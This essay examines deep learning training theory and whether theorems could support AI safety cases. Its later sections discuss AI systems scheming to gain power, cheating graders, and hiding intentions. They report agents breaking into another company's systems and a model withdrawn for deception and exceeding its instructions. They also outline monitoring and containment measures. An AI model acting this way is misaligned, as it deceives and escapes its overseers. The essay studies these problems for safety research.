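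Theorists have also derived rules for changing the batch size. Simon and colleagues describe work that treats SGD as a smooth path with random noise. This approach predicts that training follows nearly the same path if we double both the batch size and the step size and take half as many steps. For adaptive optimisers such as Adam, a similar argument implies that the step size should grow with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large needs a step size twice as large.

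### Fine-tuning is sometimes nearly linear

The neural tangent kernel describes pretraining poorly because pretraining changes a network's features. Fine-tuning starts from existing features, so small changes to the weights may be enough. Simon and colleagues cite two papers as evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to linear.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) extended the kernel theory to Adam and tested it on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning often behaved like kernel regression when a prompt turned the task into predicting a missing word, as in pretraining. The models had on the order of a hundred million weights and were trained on small datasets, so the results don't show that long fine-tuning runs on the largest models are linear.

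Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, used a similar analysis to study how a training step on one response changes the probability of others. Their analysis helps explain why direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, can make even the preferred responses less likely if it continues for too long.

This happens because of the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. Suppose the model gives three responses probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and a gradient step of size 2 pushes down the third. The step lowers the third score by 1.98 and raises the other two in proportion to their probabilities, by 1.8 and 0.18.

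| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3, pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| After | 98% | 1.9% | 0.02% |

Nearly all the probability goes to the response that was already most likely, so the second response loses most of its probability even though training did not penalise it. If the second response is the preferred one, training has to raise its score enough to offset this loss. The calculation assumes each score can change independently, but in a real model the kernel determines how a training step on one response affects the scores of others.

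### Scaling laws without a derivation

Scaling laws have probably influenced large-scale training more than any theorem. Within a family of models, the test loss falls as a power of model size, data and computation. Companies use these laws to decide how large a model to train and on how much data. But researchers measure the exponents by fitting curves to training runs. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably predict these exponents from the data and architecture in realistic settings, though recent work has made some progress.

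Small differences between exponents matter at large scale. If the reducible part of the loss shrinks like C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, a thousand times more computation leaves 71% of it. With an exponent of −0.10, 50% remains. No theorem guarantees that a curve fitted to small runs holds for larger ones.

An empirical law can also depend on the training procedure. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a transformer's width should be about 100 times its number of layers, and many later models followed this ratio. Dey and colleagues point out that the original measurements used standard scaling, which puts deep models at a disadvantage because settings tuned on shallower models don't transfer to them. With CompleteP, even models with a ratio of about 10 performed nearly as well as the best.

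### The theorems' assumptions and current practice

Developers of open models publish enough detail for readers to compare their training methods with the theorems' assumptions. Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights, about 32 billion of them active for each token, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4 report, by contrast, omits the model's size, architecture and training method, and the leading American companies generally don't publish the widths, optimisers or step sizes of their flagship models.

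| | What many of the theorems assume | Large-scale practice |
|---|---|---|
| Width and data | Width far greater than the number of training examples | Kimi K2 has a width of 7,168 and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens |
| Step size | Below a limit set by the curvature, or infinitely small | A warm-up, then large steps, then a decline |
| Optimiser | Gradient descent, SGD or gradient flow | AdamW, or a variant of Muon in Kimi K2 |
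| Passes through the data | As many as it takes to reach a very low loss | About one for most pretraining data |
| Precision | Exact real numbers | 16-bit numbers, and 8-bit numbers for much of DeepSeek-V3's training |
| Source of the data | A fixed dataset or distribution | Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs after pretraining |
| Procedure | Fixed before training starts | Engineers intervene when something goes wrong |

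With one pass through the data, a model has little chance to fit every example, and the loss on natural text can't reach zero anyway, because several words can often come next. The theorems about which solution training selects among those that fit the data perfectly, including the results on the margin bias of Adam and Muon, therefore don't describe ordinary pretraining. But one pass makes generalisation easier to analyse, because each batch is new to the model, so its loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on fresh data.

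Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outputs that it generates itself, so its training data change along with its weights. If the reward function is fixed, gradient descent still has a single objective, the average reward, but this objective can be nearly flat where the model performs worst. Suppose one response earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the model gives the rewarded response probability p. The slope of the average reward with respect to that response's score is p(1 − p). At p = 10⁻⁶ the slope is about a millionth even though the model almost always fails, so the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition holds at best with a tiny constant. Kimi K2 also judges some of its own outputs, and the judge improves during training. This changes the objective, so a proof that one fixed loss keeps falling no longer applies.

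Theorems also assume that the software implements the procedure they describe. According to Hugging Face's account of training SmolLM3 (2025), a model with three billion weights, the team restarted the run after a trillion tokens because of a bug. The software had used the same random seed on several chips that each held part of the model, so the starting weights weren't independent draws. Training still worked, but less well than it should have. Meta's report on OPT-175B (2022) describes how engineers lowered the step size by hand and restarted from earlier checkpoints when the loss diverged. A theorem about such a run would have to include the engineers' decisions in the procedure.

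Most of these differences don't affect VaultGemma's privacy guarantee, though software errors can.

### Do engineers find the theory useful?

Simon and colleagues argue that theory has begun to help practitioners. They point to hyperparameter transfer, scaling laws that guide the use of computation, new optimisers, and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. But they concede that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning".

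Lawrence Chan is more sceptical in *Quick Paper Review*, a response to their paper. He reports from conversations with deep learning engineers that these theories haven't been useful in practice for language models. He thinks the research has so far mainly produced more research explaining phenomena people already knew about. He makes an exception for techniques such as μP, but adds that people can also derive them by experiment or from simple toy models.

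Chan's evidence is informal, and he doesn't say how many engineers he spoke to or where they worked. At least some teams find μP worthwhile, since published models use it. But Simon and colleagues' list includes scaling laws, which came from measurements and still lack a derivation. The linear network above also supports Chan's point about toy models, since it gives μP's main exponents in a few lines without Tensor Programs. Such a derivation is still theory, though, and it gave engineers a specific rule to test.

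A commenter on the review argues instead that if sophisticated theories of learning can't explain the largest models, the missing explanation may lie in the data, and theorists should study the structure of text and tasks. Chan replies that experiments with random labels had already shown in 2016 that a theory of generalisation must refer to what the network is learning. He also doubts that the data can be the whole explanation, because "a rock can't generalize from any amount of pretraining".

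## Whether such theorems could support claims about AI safety

No theorem about training yet guarantees that a large model will behave safely. Existing theorems concern loss, norms, margins and averages, whereas a safety claim is about what a model does, including in situations that were rare or absent in training. Some researchers expect a better theory of training to narrow this gap, while others doubt that a theory of averages can reveal much about a particular model. Meanwhile, developers rely on testing, containment and monitoring.

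### What a safety guarantee needs

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that safety engineers have an established method of deciding which parts of the world count as the system, stating the conditions in which it will operate, and defining harm. A lift manufacturer can do all three. The system is the car, cables and brakes, the conditions include a maximum load, and harm includes a fall. Long argues that the same steps raise unsolved scientific problems when the system is a highly capable AI.

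One problem is stating the property formally. "The output lies between 0 and 1" is a formal property, but nobody has a formula for "the model doesn't deceive its users". Simon and colleagues note that functions with a human meaning are hard to describe mathematically, and invite sceptics to write down a function that tells dogs from cats using pixel values. Using a second neural network to judge what counts as deception would raise the same problem that Melo and colleagues faced, which is how to define the judge.

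The guarantee also has to cover inputs unlike the training data. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could succeed at going rogue. Developers can't safely test a model in many such situations, so they have to infer its behaviour from safer ones.

Rare failures matter because people use these models so much. A model that fails once in a million tasks and performs a billion tasks a day fails a thousand times a day. Tests can easily miss such failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a long-running model failed during limited internal use in ways that existing evaluations had not captured, which led the company to pause access.

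A bound on average error doesn't solve either of the last two problems. Suppose a theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 0.01% on data like the training data, and one in a million of those inputs is dangerous. A model could fail on every dangerous input and add only 0.0001 percentage points to its error rate. To show that it fails on at most 1% of them, the theorem would have to bound the overall error rate at one in a hundred million. If the training distribution contains no dangerous inputs, a bound on average error doesn't limit how often the model fails on them, however low the bound is.

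| Kind of theorem | Conclusion | What a safety claim would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The training loss becomes low | A reason to expect good behaviour beyond the training examples |
| Implicit bias | The weights have a large margin, small norm or low rank | A link between that quantity and the behaviour in question |
| Generalisation bound | Average error on similar inputs is low | Coverage of rare and unfamiliar inputs |
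| Differential privacy | No single example has much influence | Limits on what many examples teach together |

Some training theorems cover unfamiliar inputs. Ma and Sojoudi's result about graph search holds for every graph of a given size, including graphs not used in training. They could prove this because a correct search move has an exact definition. Extending their approach to honesty would require a similarly exact definition of honesty and a theory of much larger networks.

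### Where a convergence theorem would fit

Engineers in safety-critical industries often present their evidence as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A theorem about training could support one step of such an argument.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) identifies a possible step. In debate, AI systems argue against each other, and training rewards the one that convinces a judge. The sketch assumes that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough, and asks the developer to defend four claims:

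1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, where no debater could gain much by changing strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a fixed limit during deployment, while training continues.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

When training is modeled as a game, a convergence theorem could establish that it reaches an equilibrium. Theorists could then study the game's equilibria without examining the network's weights, which is the main attraction of reasoning about the procedure. But existing convergence theorems mostly concern a single fixed loss, and those that guarantee a global minimum need conditions such as an extremely wide network or a very small initial loss. In a game, learning may not converge at all, as with the replicator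 dynamics.

Even a proof of convergence would not support the claim about unacceptable outcomes. Suppose that disaster requires ten bad outputs in a row and that the error rate is one in a thousand. If errors are independent, the probability of ten in a row at any given point is 10⁻³⁰. But a model that waits for a good opportunity could make all ten at once and behave well for the next 10,000 outputs, and its average error rate would still be about one in a thousand. The argument therefore needs a limit on how errors cluster, which an average can't provide.

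### Learning mechanics and interpretability

Simon and colleagues propose a quantitative theory of training called learning mechanics, and one of their stated goals is to give AI safety work rigorous foundations. They argue that governments will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. They also expect the theory to help mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks.

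Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activation space. Suppose an auditor searches for a direction that corresponds to deception and finds none. If networks can represent deception in some other way, the failed search is only weak evidence that this network doesn't represent it. A theorem that training always makes networks represent concepts as directions would make this evidence much stronger for every network it covers. However, the theorem would need a formal definition of a concept or feature, which Simon and colleagues list as an open problem.

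They also hope to explain why models that start from different weights, or even have different architectures, often learn similar internal representations. A precise result would let researchers apply what they learn about one model to others. So far the evidence is mixed. Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how it is measured. Similar training also doesn't ensure similar behaviour, since the 100 BERT models scored very differently on swapped sentences.

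Chan objects in *Quick Paper Review* that learning mechanics will not be able to recover the algorithms that a particular network has learned, "let alone serve as a rigorous tool for auditing". Simon and colleagues accept much of this. They aim to predict coarse averages accurately rather than prove worst-case bounds, and they say the theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. The two sides still disagree about how useful its indirect help would be. Chan points out that simple toy models of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, have led to interpretability tools that at least one leading company uses in production. He thinks this work has been more productive than all of deep learning theory, with far less mathematics.

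A commenter on Chan's review offers an analogy from physics that clarifies the disagreement. Nearly any large collection of molecules can behave like a gas, so a few averages describe it well. But the strength of a metal part can depend on details of the individual part, such as where it has a tiny crack. A theory of averages could predict safety if it resembles gas pressure, but someone would have to inspect each model if it resembles the strength of metal. The commenter thinks deep learning has a spectrum of properties between these extremes. Nobody has established where honesty or obedience would fall on it.

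The same commenter, who wants more theory about data, points out that writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but it isn't clear how one could work this out from the three loss functions alone. A theorem about how safety training carries over from one task to another would need a way to measure how similar the tasks are. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is necessary and consider it part of their programme.

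### Singular learning theory

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains alignment in terms of training data. Developers align models mainly by choosing what to train them on, whether examples of good answers or human ratings. The data shape the structures inside the model, and those structures determine how it behaves on new inputs. The paper argues that we can't trust the result without understanding both links.

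They illustrate the danger with singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. The theory concerns Bayesian inference, which gives each setting of the weights a probability according to how well it explains n examples. Let Z be the total weight that this process gives to the region around a solution u. For large n,

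−log Z ≈ n·ℓ(u) + λ(u)·log n

Here ℓ(u) is the loss at u, and λ(u), the local learning coefficient, measures the solution's complexity. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. With a single weight w and the loss w², these values of w form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. The flatter loss w⁴ gives a length of 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. A solution with a lower λ has a larger volume of nearby weights with almost the same loss.

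Now compare a complex, aligned solution with a simple, misaligned one. Suppose the misaligned solution's λ is lower by 10 but its loss is higher by Δ. Ignoring the smaller terms, the log-odds in favour of the misaligned solution are

10 log n − nΔ

| Examples n | Δ = 0.001 | Δ = 0.000001 | Δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 82 | 92 | 92 |
| 1 million | −862 | 137 | 138 |
| 1 billion | About −1 million | −793 | 207 |

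Positive numbers favour the misaligned solution. In the first column, the aligned solution becomes favoured at about 117,000 examples, and in the second at about 190 million. A difference of 0.000001 would arise if the misaligned solution behaved badly on one training example in a million, adding one unit of loss each time. In the last column, the two solutions differ only on inputs that never occur in training, and more data of the same kind strengthen the preference for the misaligned solution. The theory therefore makes the worry about rare and unfamiliar inputs precise.

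It doesn't establish that real training works this way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD doesn't necessarily find the weights that are most probable under Bayesian inference. In the one-point linear example, all the solutions along the line have the same loss and the same λ, yet gradient descent from zero always reaches (3, 4). But they cite an encouraging experiment by Carroll and co-authors (2025) on small transformers, in which SGD first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complex one with a lower loss, in the order that the Bayesian formula suggests. The simple solution generalised and the complex one had memorised its training tasks, so a preference for simplicity can also be helpful.

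The argument also depends on the misaligned solution being simpler. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues find this plausible because human values involve many exceptions and subtle distinctions, and a shortcut could satisfy most training examples without capturing them. The formula can't confirm this, since λ depends on the network and the data, and someone would have to estimate it for both solutions. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model's actions affect which examples it sees.

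Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer the objection that developers have managed without such a theory so far by pointing to steam engines. Engineers built those by trial and error too, they argue, but needed thermodynamics to run them safely at extreme pressures and temperatures. The comparison supports research into theory in general, but it gives less reason to expect a theory of training that yields guarantees. Thermodynamics describes averages over many molecules, and engineers still inspect individual boilers for cracks.

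### Selection theorems

In 2021 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, called for a more abstract kind of result, which he named "selection theorems". These would identify properties that any sufficiently strong selection process favours, whether evolution, a competitive market or gradient descent. Such a theorem could cover every architecture because it would describe what succeeds in an environment rather than how the weights change.

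A result about betting illustrates the idea. Suppose gamblers repeatedly stake a fixed share of their wealth on an even bet that they win 60% of the time. A gambler who stakes the share s multiplies their wealth by 1 + s after a win and by 1 − s after a loss, so the average growth of the logarithm of wealth per bet is

0.6 log(1 + s) + 0.4 log(1 − s)

This is largest at s = 20%, the share that the Kelly criterion recommends. After 1,000 bets with the expected number of wins, wealth has changed as follows:

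| Share staked | Change in wealth |
|---|---|
| 10% | Grows about 3.4 million times |
| 20% | Grows about 560 million times |
| 50% | Shrinks to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its starting value |

In the long run, the gamblers who staked 20% hold nearly all the money, regardless of how they chose that share. But the theorem doesn't limit how they spend it. Selection constrains only the properties that affect success in the environment where it takes place, so once again we can't draw conclusions about a model's behaviour in situations that never came up in training. A selection theorem might still show that some environments favour long-term planning or an internal model of the world, which could be a useful safety warning even if it guaranteed nothing.

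Gradient descent doesn't compare all possible models and keep the best. It can settle at a flat point with a high loss. To apply a selection theorem to a training run, one would first have to prove that the run comes close enough to the optimum for the theorem's conclusion to hold.

### Does training favour schemers?

The dispute over scheming is a good test of whether theorems about implicit bias could settle a question that safety researchers care about. Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines whether advanced AIs might be schemers, models that behave well during training in order to gain power later. A schemer and an honest model could earn the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't determine which one training produces.

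One argument for expecting schemers is that more possible schemers than honest models would earn a high reward, so training seems more likely to find a schemer. An honest model needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because it would behave well for strategic reasons whatever it wanted.

A related argument for expecting schemers is that SGD may favour simple models, and schemers can have such varied goals that some of those goals should be very simple. Carlsmith complains in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* that discussions of this topic often leave "simplicity" too vague. A schemer also needs more computation than an honest model, because it has to work out how to appear honest.

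In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1 to 100, the correct label is positive for numbers above 50, and the training data contain the labels of all the odd numbers. There are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) ways to label the even numbers, and a typical one is wrong on about half of them. Counting functions therefore predicts that networks will fail on new inputs, but real networks often succeed.

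Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, answered that one should instead count programs or settings of the weights. In the same example, suppose the model labels every number above some threshold positive. Only thresholds between 49 and 51 fit the odd numbers, and all of them label at least 49 of the 50 even numbers correctly. Counting settings of the weights therefore predicts good generalisation, so Belrose and Pope's objection doesn't refute a counting argument about scheming that uses weights. But to make that argument, someone would have to show that schemers occupy more of the space of weights, which nobody knows how to measure.

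Counting weights isn't enough either, because training doesn't pick solutions at random, even in the one-point linear example.

Carlsmith responded that if Belrose and Pope have evidence that SGD's biases actively disfavour schemers, they should argue for that directly. A counting argument might justify concern in someone who knew nothing about those biases, but evidence about them could override it. He also stressed that his report contains arguments that depend on the path training takes. For example, a model might acquire a long-term goal early on and later, once it understood that it was in training, start behaving well to protect that goal.

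| Argument | Assumption about training | What existing theorems provide |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Training is roughly as likely to pick one high-reward model as another | Theorems for simple models contradict this, since the start and the optimiser strongly favour some solutions |
| Simplicity | Training prefers simple models, and schemers are simpler in the relevant sense | Exact measures of simplicity for some models, but no comparison between schemers and honest models |
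| Belrose and Pope's optimism | The bias that lets networks generalise also disfavours schemers | Proofs of good average accuracy, which a schemer could share |
| Early long-term goals | Goals form before the model understands its training | The order of learning in kernel and linear models, where nothing corresponds to a goal |

Belrose and Pope have a strong case against treating all high-reward models as equally likely. Their positive conclusion needs more support, because the evidence that networks generalise comes mostly from inputs on which a schemer would also do well. The two-layer networks that Frei and colleagues studied were accurate but easy to attack. This result rules out a general inference from good average performance to a benign bias, though it isn't evidence of scheming, because these networks have no goals.

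A theorem that settled the dispute would need a mathematical definition of a schemer and a bound on the probability that a specified training procedure produces one. A schemer is hard to define by behaviour alone, since it may act just like an honest model until an opportunity arises. Defining it by internal goals requires an account of goals in networks, which nobody has.

### What developers rely on now

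In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence about behaviour from smaller-scale training and evaluations. This approach assumes that small runs provide evidence about large ones. Some theory supports transferring step sizes between model sizes, but no comparable theory exists for alignment.

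OpenAI went further on 28 September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

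The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the safeguards in more detail:

- *Alignment training.* Developers clean up the training tasks, penalise attempts to cheat and track whether the model recognises that it is under test. Automated graders don't see the model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions there.
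- *Containment.* Developers use versions of the model from partway through training to attack the isolated environments that hold it, then repair any weaknesses.
- *Monitoring.* An automated system watches for misaligned actions, alerts someone on call and pauses the affected run. Developers keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter later.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that these measures would be enough, but thinks full implementation would be a huge improvement on current practice. He also quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more willing to exceed its instructions. Good results for one model therefore didn't carry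 over to the next in the same family.

None of these safeguards depends on a theorem about what training produces. But Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers should be able to make, and one of them, that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, is about the procedure itself. The other three concern test results, behaviour during internal use, and whether anyone would notice subversive reasoning.

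Simple mathematics can help with the claim about rewards. If training can adjust each response's score independently, a response with probability p and reward r has its score pushed in proportion to p(r − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward. Training therefore encourages any response that earns more than average. Suppose a model can either attempt a task honestly or cheat, success earns 1, and the grader catches 90% of cheating:

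| Task | Honest attempt, average reward | Cheating, if caught attempts earn 0 | Cheating, if caught attempts earn −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (honest attempts succeed 40% of the time) | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| Hard (honest attempts succeed 5% of the time) | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.80 |

Without a penalty, the same grader discourages cheating on the easy task and encourages it on the hard one. The penalty removes the incentive in both cases, as long as the grader catches 90% of attempts. If it catches only 40%, cheating earns 0.2 on average even with the penalty, so training encourages it on the hard task. A developer can't easily measure the catch rate, because missed attempts look like successes. The model might also learn which methods of cheating go unnoticed, and those earn the full reward every time.

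Showing that a training procedure gives a model no incentive to subvert its developers would support a safety case, but it doesn't prove that the model won't try. In a real network, responses share weights, so rewarding one behaviour can strengthen others that were never rewarded.

OpenAI doesn't yet treat alignment training as sufficient. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company can't fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depends more on isolation and monitoring at that stage. It has decided to train frontier models without live internet access. These measures limit the damage an untrustworthy model could do, whether or not anyone can predict what training will produce.

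### Would cheaper proofs help?

AI systems may soon make proofs much easier to produce, which would help most where theorists already know what they want to prove. An automated prover could search for smaller constants in the width requirement of Du and colleagues, or extend a result from gradient flow to AdamW with mini-batches. It could also handle conditions too long and specific for a person to work with, such as a list of measurements from one training run.

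The case for studying training might also weaken if properties of individual networks became easy to prove. Part of the appeal of a theorem about the training procedure is that one proof covers many networks, and this matters less if a new proof for each network takes little work. However, some true properties of a large network may have no short proof, which would make them hard to verify directly.

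If the main obstacle is stating the right theorem, a faster prover doesn't remove it. Given a poor definition of honesty, it would just prove that a model satisfies that definition. But it could help researchers improve definitions by searching for counterexamples. Suppose someone defines a model as honest if its answers always match what a simple detector reads from its internal activations. The prover might construct a network that gives false answers but still meets this definition, because it writes those answers into the activations the detector reads. Researchers would then know to try another definition.

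People would still have to judge whether each counterexample reveals a real flaw and whether the final definition captures what they care about. In reply to the suggestion that AI will understand itself before people do, Simon and colleagues argue that some human oversight will be necessary unless we trust AI systems to police themselves, and that a theory people can follow makes oversight easier. Nobody has to read every step of a machine-checked proof, but someone has to understand the theorem's statement and assumptions well enough to decide whether they apply to the model in question.
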